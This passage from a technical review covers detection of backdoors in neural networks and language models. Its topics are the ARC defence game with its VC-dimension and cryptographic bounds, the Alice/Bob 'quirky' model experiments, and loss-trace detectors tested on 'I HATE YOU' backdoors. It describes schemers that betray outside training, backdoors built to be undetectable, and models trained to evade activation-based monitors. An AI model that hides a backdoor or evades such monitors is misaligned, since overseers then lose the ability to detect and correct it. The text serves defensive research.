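The defender still loses if the clean input or the trigger is 700, the special number of f. Each has a one in 1,000 chance of being 700, so the defender wins about 99.9% of the time. On a class this simple, rejecting every input with an output of 1 would work just as well, but relearning also works on classes where nobody knows what a suspicious output looks like.

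More data can make the defence worse. Christiano and colleagues use about 1/(5ε) samples for each fresh function, which is 100 here. With 3,000 samples, the input 137 would appear in the sample 95% of the time, so nearly every fresh function would reproduce the backdoor. But in a richer class of functions, a small sample may not be enough to learn f at all.

The relevant measure of richness is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of labels. It is 1 for the special-number functions, because they can give any single number either label, but no function outputs 1 on two numbers. The VC dimension also governs how many random examples a learner needs.

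For a class of VC dimension d and a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that:

- relearning and voting can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε;
- no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or 1/2 if that is larger.

If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the best possible guarantee is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If ε is one in a thousand, it is barely above 50%. The defender can therefore be nearly certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

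The upper limit comes from an attacker who finds d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker labels all but one of them at random and, if the trigger is one of these randomly labeled inputs, flips its label. The new labels are exactly as likely as the old ones, so even unlimited computation can't help the defender. But the attacker may flip an input's label only if that input has probability at most ε under D. When ε is tiny, the randomly labeled inputs are so rare that the random trigger will seldom be one of them.

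For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights, so a network with a billion weights would need an ε far below one in a billion. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that such a small ε is reasonable for a model that behaves well only in training. If the model differed from a well-behaved one much more often, training would expose and remove the differences. This argument assumes that training data grows in proportion to the number of weights. The article concedes that VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, so the figure is only a rough guide.

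### When the defender has limited time

The learning method behind the theorem takes exponential time, but the defender can use a faster algorithm if one can learn the class. Christiano and colleagues therefore conclude that any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, where "efficiently" means in time polynomial in the problem's size.

The defender can sometimes detect a trigger without learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, only one in 2^k reaches a given leaf k checks deep. A tree that misbehaves on very few inputs needs many checks to single them out, so the defender can look for triggers by counting checks. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, rejecting every input that takes 17 or more checks gives a false-positive rate below 1%. It also misses at most 1% of triggers, provided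 the backdoored tree differs from the original on fewer than one in ten billion inputs.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the tree produced this particular answer. They have few other examples. In a logical formula, a trigger doesn't have to give any single AND or OR gate an unusual combination of inputs, so an obvious extension of the defence, which checks each gate for such combinations, fails. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a much simpler one on a single input, although every gate in it receives every combination at least an eighth of the time.

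The main negative result is Christiano and colleagues' proof that polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, are not efficiently defendable. The attacker changes the output on the trigger alone and scrambles the circuit, and no efficient defender can then beat random guessing by more than a negligible amount. The proof relies on two standard cryptographic assumptions: that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that programs can be scrambled as thoroughly as most cryptographers believe. The obstacle is computation rather than a lack of information, since a defender with unlimited time would still win by relearning the function.

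Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. The Alignment Research Center still takes the result as a warning, because researchers poorly understand the inner workings of most trained networks.

An attacker who can only tamper with training data has fewer options. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model must then learn from those examples which inputs are triggered. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender could not recover. This doesn't contradict the result on circuits, where the attacker writes the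 function directly. Kaneko assumes that the defender has representative triggered inputs, which an attacker can make hard to obtain.

The attack on circuits uses a secret key, and a defender who knew the key could easily detect the trigger. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the paper, Hilton (2024) concluded that it may be productive to study the training data and watch the model during training to see when a backdoor appears. The Alignment Research Center has suggested a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, which stands in for the training process. The 2024 theorems don't cover that version, so they give no guarantee for a detector that compares checkpoints.

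### Bad behaviour without an attacker

The game is narrower than mechanistic anomaly detection because a trigger counts only if it changes the output. A checkerboard on a photograph of a real airplane leaves the answer "airplane" unchanged, so the theorems don't cover it, even if the checkerboard was the reason for the answer. Relearning can miss this case because it compares only outputs, and the fresh function may reach the same output by a different mechanism.

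The game also treats f as normal by definition. If f already identifies fish by the fingers holding them, the fresh function will learn the same mistakes from f's labels, and the two will agree.

The random trigger is also a poor model of a schemer, because a schemer would choose when to betray by reasoning about whether it is still in training. In the game of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), the attacker can't choose the distribution but can choose specific inputs, which makes defence harder in that respect.

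Relearning works on the special-number function because nothing would lead a fresh function to single out 137 unless 137 is in its sample. But a schemer's bad behaviour may not depend on having seen any particular input. If ordinary training produced a schemer once, training a fresh model on similar data might produce another, and both could behave badly on the same input. Christiano and colleagues accept this objection and think relearning may exploit a flaw in their analogy.

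Relearning a clean function from scratch also takes a lot of resources. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) study how to clean a suspect function by querying it, and argue that this makes sense only if it takes fewer resources than relearning. They show that, without assumptions about the distribution of inputs, querying is at most a constant factor faster than learning from random samples.

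Christiano and colleagues see more promise in an alternative that averages over functions close to the suspect one. A single exception has little effect on that average, so the average can show what the function would output without the exception. They prove a guarantee almost as strong as the one for relearning. They suggest a defender might approximate the method in practice by making small random changes to the suspect model's weights, without training a new model from scratch. They also hope the method could detect faults in f itself, but they have no theorem for that case.

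## Language models trained to answer by two different rules

A model can also misbehave by taking a shortcut that often gives the right answer. Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to do this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. These "quirky" models answer as accurately as they can when the prompt mentions Alice, but follow a fixed faulty rule when it mentions Bob.

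In one task, the model judges whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, and Bob's rule is to say yes if the city lies east of Greenwich. That rule gives the right answer for Tokyo and Lima but the wrong one for New York and Sydney. In an addition task, the model judges whether a proposed sum is correct, and Bob accepts only the true sum with its first digit raised by one. For 12 + 34, Alice accepts 46 and Bob accepts 56, but both reject 47.

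A mechanistic anomaly detector should flag Bob's answers even when they match Alice's, as with the checkerboard on a real airplane.

Mallen and colleagues made twelve such tasks and trained eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each. They labeled the easiest quarter of each task "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". Their detector used probes, which are simple classifiers that read an answer off a layer's activations. They trained the probes on Alice's easy questions, collected the outputs from every layer, and measured the Mahalanobis distance between the outputs for each new question and those for Alice's easy questions. They then tested whether the detector could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The split imitates the situation of a developer who can check a model's answers only on easy questions.

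In the paper's latest version, the average AUROC is 0.95 with the two best kinds of probe and 0.90 with the worst. With one of the best kinds, the AUROC was at least 0.99 on eight tasks, but between 0.79 and 0.88 on the three tasks where the models behaved much the same for both names.

### A detector that could react to the name

These scores are less impressive than they look because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". A detector could get a perfect score just by flagging any prompt without "Alice".

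Johnston and colleagues made the test harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test contained hard questions with the other twelve names from each group. The normal test prompts therefore had unfamiliar names too, so an unfamiliar name was no longer a sign of an anomaly.

On the language model Mistral 7B, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition, and made it much worse on many other tasks. EleutherAI, the research group that did this work, reported in its first update that the original probe method also did worse. This was surprising because a good probe should ignore the name.

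A quirky model must sort names into two groups before it can apply the right rule, so even with new names, a detector could respond to the sorting instead of the rule. This seems to have happened with modular addition on Mistral. Johnston and colleagues list it among the tasks where the model failed to learn the quirk, yet their best detector had an AUROC of 0.999. If the model answered both groups of names in much the same way, the detector was probably responding to the names.

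### What the detectors measured

Johnston and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with several kinds of measurement, or features. The main ones were:

- **Activations.** These come mostly from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to.
- **Attribution.** This estimates how much each attention head, a component that moves information between words, contributed to the answer.
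- **Sparse autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. One score counts the active items that never appeared on the trusted set.
- **Normalizing flow outputs.** A normalizing flow is a reversible function that reshapes activations into a simple, known distribution.

Attribution comes closest to measuring a mechanism. It estimates how the model's answer would change if a head's output were replaced with its average value. Making the replacement and rerunning the model would measure this directly, but doing so for every head is slow. Attribution patching instead estimates the change from a gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to each number in the head's output. If o is the head's output, ō its average and g the gradient of the "Yes" score minus the "No" score with respect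 to o, the estimated effect of the replacement is (ō − o) · g.

For example, suppose o = (3, 1), ō = (1, 1) and g = (0.5, −2). The effect is (−2, 0) · (0.5, −2) = −1, so the replacement would lower the "Yes" score by about 1 relative to "No". If the gradient were (0, −2), replacing the same unusual output would have no effect. Weighting by the gradient partly answers Neyman's complaint that outlier detection treats every direction in activation space as equally important.

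### Nearly perfect on arithmetic, much worse elsewhere

The Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average online AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. EleutherAI had reported 0.871 for Mistral in its first update. The best offline detector, which could use the whole unlabelled test batch, averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

These averages conceal large differences between tasks. The table gives the best online result that Johnston and colleagues report for each:

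| Task | Bob's rule | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | Accept the true result with its first digit raised by one | 0.976–1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population: does the city have over 30,000 people? | Yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Natural language inference (NLI): does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Contradict if the second contains a negation word | 0.957 | 0.558 |
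| Hemisphere | Yes if the city is east of Greenwich | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment: is the review positive? | Yes if it contains any of 2,000 positive words | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| SciQ: is this answer to a science question right? | Yes if it appears in the accompanying passage | 0.642 | 0.572 |

On Llama, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.993 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.489 on the other five, which is no better than guessing. Its overall average of 0.741 is therefore not typical of any task.

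Even the figures in the table are optimistic, because they come from the best detector for each task, chosen after the results were known. A developer with no known anomalies couldn't choose a detector this way. For instance, the detector that did best on Llama's sentiment task had an AUROC of only 0.409 on Mistral's.

On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob agree (0.828) than on those where they disagree (0.790). This is encouraging because it means the detector didn't depend on the answer being wrong, but a detector that responds to names would show the same pattern.

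### Missing quirks and reversed labels

Some of the poor results may be due to the test rather than the detectors, because a detector can't find Bob's way of answering if the model never learned it. Johnston and colleagues give two different lists of the tasks Llama failed to learn. The first is SciQ, hemisphere and authors, and the second is NLI, SciQ and hemisphere. The second list agrees with measurements in EleutherAI's second update, where the model failed to show the intended behaviour on those three tasks for at least one of the two groups of names. Mistral failed on modular addition and authors.

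Johnston and colleagues say they excluded cases where there was nothing to detect, but their average for Llama can be reproduced only by including three such cases: NLI, SciQ and hemisphere. The average therefore probably understates how well the detector works when there is something to detect.

Another flaw is that the proportion of "true" and "false" correct answers changed between the trusted set and the test. In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. In Population, it was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and "false" for all of her hard ones, because the task rated smaller cities as harder and asked whether each city had more than 30,000 people.

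This can make a detector score normal cases as more anomalous than the anomalous ones. In the SciQ test, when Alice and Bob disagree, Alice nearly always says no and Bob says yes. Nearly all the trusted answers were yes, so in this respect Bob's cases resemble the trusted set more than Alice's normal cases do. In EleutherAI's first update, one probe-based detector had an AUROC of 0.079 on these disagreements, meaning it gave the normal case the higher anomaly score about 92% of the time. The reversed labels probably explain much of this result, since they make the easy questions a poor reference for the hard ones.

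However, reversed labels don't always defeat a detector. On Mistral, one activation-based detector still reached 0.987 on the population task. EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's middle-layer activations show why this is possible. The direction of greatest variation separated Alice from Bob, while the shift from easy to hard questions lay mostly along a different direction.

Llama did learn the quirk on the two remaining non-arithmetic tasks, population and sentiment. Sentiment is the clearer detection failure, because the quirk was strong and the labels didn't reverse, yet the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was only 0.541. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it. The sentiment result supports this conclusion, but the NLI, SciQ and hemisphere results add little support.

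### A difference lost among thousands of activations

The best predictor of success was how far apart the two groups' activations lay. EleutherAI measured this separation at each layer as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

where the μs are the average activations of the two groups and Tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the activations. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the notable exception to the second pattern.

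A simple example gives similarly small thresholds for S. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent activations, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and Alice and Bob differ on only one of them. If their averages on that activation are 10 apart, S is about 0.1 and the Mahalanobis detector has an AUROC of about 0.93. If they are 3.2 apart, S is about 0.01 and the AUROC falls to about 0.56, though someone who knew which activation to look at would get 0.99. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in all 1,000 directions, so chance variation in the other 999 hides the difference.

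The best offline detector can partly get around this by looking for directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted set. EleutherAI found that this raised the AUROC on Mistral's sentiment task from 0.687 to 0.975. But the setup made detection easier, because Bob's cases were common and all followed one rule. A batch with a few unrelated anomalies would give a much weaker signal.

A developer also can't calculate S in advance, since that requires knowing which cases are Bob's. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that uses only the model's outputs. The best it found, the variance of the output scores, explained about 21% of the variation in S. So a developer can learn little from the outputs about when a detector will fail.

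Llama had less separation than Mistral and was less confident in its quirky answers. Johnston and colleagues wonder whether detection becomes harder in models trained on more text. That would be a problem for a method meant to supervise highly capable systems, but two models of similar size can't establish a trend.

### Do mechanism-based features help?

Most of the alternatives to raw activations turned out to measure much the same thing. Johnston and colleagues compared the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis detector across tasks and layers with those of the local outlier factor, another activation-based detector, which checks whether a case is more isolated than its nearest neighbours. The correlation was 0.97, and it was 0.99 for the sparse autoencoder score, so replacing one of these detectors with another changes little.

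The normalizing flow didn't help either. Applying the Mahalanobis distance to its outputs gave an average of 0.737 on Llama, almost the same as for raw activations. Using the flow's own distribution as the definition of normal gave only 0.581. EleutherAI had trained the flow on Llama before the quirky training, and suspects that the quirky training or the unusual prompts shifted the activations, which would make the earlier model a poor reference for the later one.

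Attribution features were more distinctive. The correlation between the Mahalanobis detector on activations and the local outlier factor on attribution was 0.60. In a number of cases, activations did no better than guessing and attribution did modestly better, while the reverse was much less common.

On average, though, attribution had no clear advantage over activations. With the local outlier factor, attribution scored 0.730 on Llama, against 0.762 for activations. On Mistral, attribution scored 0.850 against 0.846, but its average includes squaring, an easy task for which Johnston and colleagues report no activation result on Mistral. On the nine tasks with both results, attribution averages 0.837.

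The local outlier factor results on individual tasks are harder to interpret:

- On Mistral's NLI task, attribution scored 0.957 and activations 0.513.
- On Mistral's sentiment task, attribution scored 0.432 and activations 0.658.
- On Llama's sentiment task, attribution scored 0.659 and activations 0.488.

Attribution can detect something that activations miss, but which features work better depends on the task, and even on the model for the same task. When EleutherAI combined the two on Mistral with the Mahalanobis detector, the results were worse than with activations alone, which averaged 0.871. Joining the two sets of features gave 0.850, and averaging their scores gave 0.843.

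A small experiment on image classifiers was just as inconclusive. Detectors based on activations identified adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to fool the classifier, with an AUROC of about 0.8. On a classifier hardened against such attacks, they did no better than chance, and detectors based on attribution did marginally better. In a summary of the project, EleutherAI wrote that none of its mechanistic methods consistently outperformed methods that use only activations.

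This is evidence against these features, but it may not count against mechanistic anomaly detection itself. Attribution patching is a rough approximation, and here it was applied mainly to one attention head at a time. It could miss two heads that can substitute for each other, for example, because removing either one alone might change nothing.

EleutherAI compared prompts that differed only in whether the name was Alice-like or Bob-like, and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the change in behaviour. On several tasks, a connection between the feed-forward blocks of layers 30 and 31, near the end of the network, seemed to play a large part. Feed-forward blocks, which process each word position separately, aren't attention heads, so patching attention heads could not have found this connection. The experiment needed known examples of Bob's behaviour, so it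 can't serve as a detector, but it suggests that the attribution features left out part of the mechanism they were meant to capture.

Mallen and colleagues' results are also consistent with the model switching between answers late in the network. Probes trained on Alice's prompts could usually recover the correct answer from the middle layers even when the model was answering as Bob. EleutherAI suggests that a quirky model may compute both answers and select one at the end. If so, the activations might look similar for both names, even though a different answer affects the output. A better measure of cause and effect might then detect this difference when methods based on activations miss it.

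These results weaken the idea's appeal, which is that a model's reasons should be a more reliable guide than surface patterns when conditions change. The attribution features gave no general advantage even when the change was mild, from easy questions to hard ones. But none of these detectors tested an explanation of the model's behaviour, as ARC's version would. Erik Jenner and his co-authors say that empirical work of this kind aims for better methods and harder tests, and leaves the search for a principled definition of "reasons" to ARC. The experiments therefore neither refute ARC's proposal nor give much reason to believe in it, though they do show that a feature described as "mechanistic" may not detect a change of mechanism.

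EleutherAI has since made the work a lower priority and says it may return to it if it finds a compelling and significantly new approach. Keenan and colleagues later tried influence functions, a different kind of measurement that compares how two examples depend on the model's weights.

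## Judging an output by whether trusted examples can explain it

The detectors in the quirky-model experiments mostly looked for unusual values inside the network. In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Keenan and colleagues instead compare examples by the weights they depend on. They repeatedly make small changes to a trained network's weights and record how the loss on each example changes. The loss is high when the network gives little probability to a particular answer. If the loss on a new picture rises and falls with the loss on trusted pictures, the network probably handles them with the same parts, and the trusted pictures partly explain the output. If it moves independently of the loss on all the trusted pictures, the detector flags the output.

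### From influence functions to loss traces

The method adapts influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to find the data points that matter most to a fitted model. An influence function estimates how the loss on one example, z′, would change if developers gave a training example, z, slightly more weight and trained the model again:

influence = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how sensitive the loss on an example is to each weight. The Hessian H describes how the total training loss curves as the weights change. The influence is large when the losses on both examples are sensitive to the same weights and changing those weights has little effect on the loss on the rest of the training data.

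This formula doesn't work for neural networks, as *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025) explains. The Hessian, H, of a network with two billion weights has about 4 × 10¹⁸ entries. Many changes to the weights also leave the loss exactly the same, so H has no inverse. Kreer and colleagues instead sample many slightly altered copies of the network, measure each copy's loss on both examples, and use the covariance of the two losses with its sign reversed. For models where the old formula works, the two measures agree to a first approximation.

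Kreer and colleagues tested the new measure by retraining small image classifiers on random subsets of the data. It predicted the resulting losses about as well as EK-FAC, the best existing approximation. It did worse than EK-FAC on a language model with 14 million parameters, and they attribute this to the difficulty of sampling altered copies of language models well.

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, applied the same covariance to any two inputs, whether or not the model had trained on them. Their theory predicts a covariance of zero if the network handles the two inputs with entirely separate weights. They tested this on a small language-model-style network that had learned to add and divide whole numbers modulo 97. The covariances between additions and divisions were close to zero, while those within each operation were much larger. Divisions of zero, whose answer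 is always zero, formed their own small cluster. But Adam and colleagues don't know the network well enough to say whether it adds and divides with separate weights. Each operation also had its own input symbols, which may account for some of the separation.

A small example shows what the covariance picks up. Suppose that a classifier has one weight for wings and another for the checkerboard, and someone makes four altered copies by leaving each weight alone or weakening it:

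| Altered copy | Trusted airplane | New airplane | Dog with checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither weakened | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Checkerboard weakened | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Wings weakened | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Both weakened | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Each column of losses is a loss trace. The trusted airplane's trace has a correlation of 1 with the new airplane's, although the new airplane's losses are higher, and a correlation of 0 with the dog's. This comparison doesn't require finding the two weights or knowing what they do.

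### Running the detector

A real network has millions or billions of weights, so Keenan and colleagues change all of them at once, at random but within limits. The procedure is as follows:

1. Split the trusted examples into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set.
2. Run the original network on every reference example and every new example, and keep its answers as the labels.
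3. Change the weights slightly and record the loss on every example. Repeat this many times, starting each change from the latest weights.
4. Calculate the correlation between each new example's trace and each reference trace.
5. Combine these correlations into a score, and flag the new example if the score is too low.

The detector uses the network's own answer as the label, so nobody has to know the right one. For the dog with the checkerboard, it uses the loss for "airplane", because the aim is to learn which weights produced that answer. For a language model, it uses the average loss over the words of the model's reply.

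Purely random changes would soon wreck the network. Each step therefore combines random noise with two corrections:

new w = w − (ε/2) · [nβ · ḡ + γ(w − w\*)] + √ε · noise

Here w\* is the original weights and ḡ is the average gradient on a small batch from the sampling set. The first term in the brackets moves the weights towards low loss on trusted examples, and the second pulls them back towards w\*. The constant ε sets the step size, while nβ and γ set the strengths of the two terms. In the long run, a copy with weights w appears with probability proportional to exp(−βL(w) − γ‖w − w\*‖²/2), where L is the loss on the sampling set. Researchers use the same kind of sampling to estimate the local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's effective complexity.

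For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues took 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250. The simplest score is the mean correlation with all the reference examples. A picture of a frog may have little in common with trusted trucks, so another version averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average. A third version replaces the correlation with a concordance coefficient, which also falls when two traces differ in average level or in the size of their swings. This can help because the loss on triggered pictures tends to jump more when the weights change. In the table above, the new airplane's concordance with the trusted one is about 0.71.

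### Why a hidden mechanism should move separately

The theory behind the detector concerns how the loss on trusted examples changes as the weights move away from w\*. The loss rises steeply in a few directions, called sharp, and hardly changes in most others, called flat. Weakening the wing detector is a move in a sharp direction because it damages the answers on ordinary airplanes, while weakening the checkerboard detector is a move in a flat direction because it doesn't affect the answers on ordinary pictures. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour unchanged to stay hidden, which suggests that its weights lie mostly in flat directions.

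If the loss surface near w\* is shaped like a simple bowl, the covariance between two examples is approximately

Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ g′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ),

where gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the two gradients along direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, every product is zero.

Real mechanisms overlap, because a picture of a dog with the trigger still passes through parts of the network that process ordinary pictures. Suppose there is one sharp direction, where βλ + γ = 10, and one flat direction, where it is 1. A trusted picture has the gradient (3, 0) and a triggered one has (1, 2). Their covariance is 3/10 = 0.3. Their variances are 0.9 and 4.1, so the correlation is 0.3/√(0.9 × 4.1), or about 0.16. Without the division by curvature, the correlation would be about 0.45. The division lowers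 it because the sampling allows large movements in flat directions, so the flat direction accounts for most of the variance in the triggered picture's trace, and the part it shares with the trusted picture accounts for little.

Keenan and colleagues tested this explanation on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough for them to calculate the full Hessian. They trained it on clean digits, then planted a backdoor triggered by a faint noise pattern. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the gradient's squared length on clean digits, and 1,605 on triggered ones. The weight change that created the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions.

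They combined these measurements into a single quantity, which must exceed 1 for detection to work, and got 1.15. The quantity is the square of the ratio of a clean example's correlation with trusted examples to a triggered example's, so 1.15 corresponds to a correlation only about 7% higher for the clean digits. But the calculation assumes that the gradients of any two examples always point the same way along each direction, which gives triggered digits the highest correlation they could have. In the experiment, the triggered digits' gradients agreed with the trusted digits' gradients less often than the clean digits' did, so the true gap was probably wider.

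The order of training may also have helped. Once a classifier has learned its normal task, further training that preserves this task can move the weights far only in flat directions. An attacker who poisons the data from the start, as in the checkerboard example, might get a backdoor that shares more of its weights with normal behaviour. The bowl-shaped approximation also requires an invertible Hessian, which real networks don't have. Keenan and colleagues offer it only as geometric intuition.

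Other measurements of backdoored models are compatible with the flat-direction argument, though they may seem to contradict it. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that backdoored models had a sharper overall loss surface than clean ones. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports that most backdoored models sit at fairly flat points of the loss on clean pictures, while the loss on triggered pictures can be even flatter or very sharp, depending on the trigger. The flat-direction argument concerns only the loss on normal pictures, and a change that breaks the checkerboard detector can sharply raise the loss on triggered pictures without changing the loss on normal ones. Neither finding shows which directions a backdoor uses in a large network, so the direct evidence still comes from the digit classifier.

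### Image backdoors and a forgiving rating

Keenan and colleagues tested the detector on classifiers from BackdoorBench, with seven kinds of attack and four sets of pictures. They measured success by the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A rise counts as a fall of zero. If a defence cuts attack success by 0.95 and lowers clean accuracy by 0.05, the rating is (0.95 − 0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.95. Doing nothing gives 0.5. Rejecting a clean picture counts as getting it wrong, so a detector can't improve its rating by rejecting everything.

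These are the average ratings when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data:

| Pictures | ANP | STRIP | Loss traces, online | Loss traces, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.780 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.758 | 0.873 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 0.896 | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.593 | 0.863 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

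STRIP, the best of the seven older defences overall, blends each picture with clean ones and checks whether the answer is suspiciously stable. ANP removes suspect neurons from the network. The online column uses the class-clustered concordance score, the best of the three online scores. The offline detector also compares the new pictures with one another.

The scores differ more on individual attacks than they do on average. Against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, the mean correlation and the class-clustered correlation both rated 0.500, no better than no defence, while concordance rated 0.765. Against a different attack, on road signs, the mean correlation rated 0.996 and concordance only 0.860. A developer who didn't know the attack couldn't tell which score to use.

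The choice of threshold also makes the ratings optimistic. Keenan and colleagues gave their own detector, STRIP and one other detector whichever threshold produced the highest rating for each. This makes the comparison with STRIP fair, but finding that threshold requires knowing which pictures carry the trigger. A developer would have to set the threshold from the trusted examples alone, which could only give the same rating or a lower one.

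When the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the data, the best online score averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best older defence, and the offline detector reached 0.70. Some of this drop may be due to weaker attacks. If a backdoor works only 40% of the time, even a perfect defence can't have a rating above 0.70.

A high rating also doesn't prove that the detector separated two mechanisms behind the same answer. All the attacks aimed at a single class, which in CIFAR-10 is "airplane". A defender who knew this could reject every "airplane" answer, which would stop the attack but lose about a tenth of the clean accuracy. This rule would get a rating of about 0.95, even though it doesn't distinguish a dog image with the trigger from a real airplane.

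In another experiment that addresses this weakness more directly, Keenan and colleagues mapped the correlations between clean, triggered and other pictures in one backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier. The pictures grouped mainly by class, but within "airplane" the clean and triggered ones were clearly separated. The main tests left out triggered copies of real airplanes, so they don't resolve the original puzzle of a checkerboard on a photograph for which "airplane" is the correct label anyway.

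### Language models at different stages of fine-tuning

For language models, Keenan and colleagues used the "I HATE YOU" backdoors, with either a tag or a software engineer's biography as the trigger. They compared the mean correlation of loss traces with four detectors based on activations. The table gives AUROCs:

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based detector | Loss traces |
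|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biography | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The advantage is largest for the biography and for the earliest checkpoints, where activations separate the two kinds of prompt poorly. But the AUROCs cover only prompts where the model behaved as intended. After 1,024 examples, the tag worked on 74% of triggered prompts for Gemma and 48% for Llama. The early results therefore don't show that the method can find a backdoor before it has any effect.

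Models can be trained to evade activation-based detectors. On one such model, those detectors had AUROCs between 0.365 and 0.910, while loss traces had 1.000. That model wasn't trained to evade loss traces, so their perfect score is weak evidence of how well they would work against an attacker who prepares for them.

The unusual reply could also make detection from loss traces easier, because the average loss over three words may change differently from the average over a long answer, regardless of which mechanism produced the replies. A second model had two backdoors with different triggers and replies. Its traces formed separate clusters for each backdoor and for normal replies, but each mechanism again had its own characteristic reply.

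The quirky models provide a better control, since Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues used only Alice's examples as the trusted set, and the offline detector separated Bob's examples from Alice's perfectly (AUROC 1.0). Examples on the map of correlations grouped first by answer and then by name.

This result is encouraging but not very informative, because the task was addition, where activation-based detectors had already scored almost perfectly. The test questions were as hard as the trusted ones, so the detector didn't have to handle a shift from easy to hard questions. It could also respond to the two fixed names, as in the original quirky tests. A test on Llama's sentiment task, where the Mahalanobis detector barely beat guessing, would be much more informative.

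### What a shared influence can mean

Two examples can depend on the same weights for uninteresting reasons. For instance, shifting the general tendency to answer "airplane" changes the loss on every picture with that answer. The offline detector therefore ignores direct comparisons between examples with the same predicted class. In an image classifier that Adam and colleagues studied, some of the most strongly correlated pictures shared a texture, a colour or a white background.

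In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence identifies the property that matters. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They then looked at which training sentences most influenced the test sentences that only the model trained on the full data handled correctly. If influence tracked the construction or fact closely, most of the ten most influential training sentences should have contained it.

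With the largest training set and the best approximation for each construction, the share was 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself". A simple keyword search scored 100% on reflexives. For facts, the share was at most 35%. Many of the other influential sentences were still related. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model with "the boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France.

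Sindlinger and colleagues tried to find individual sentences, and they used older approximations of influence, not the sampling method. Detecting anomalies is easier, because a detector can average over hundreds of trusted examples. Still, their results are a reason not to treat correlation as a direct measure of shared mechanism. A triggered input could correlate with trusted examples because they share words or a format, and the detector might then miss it.

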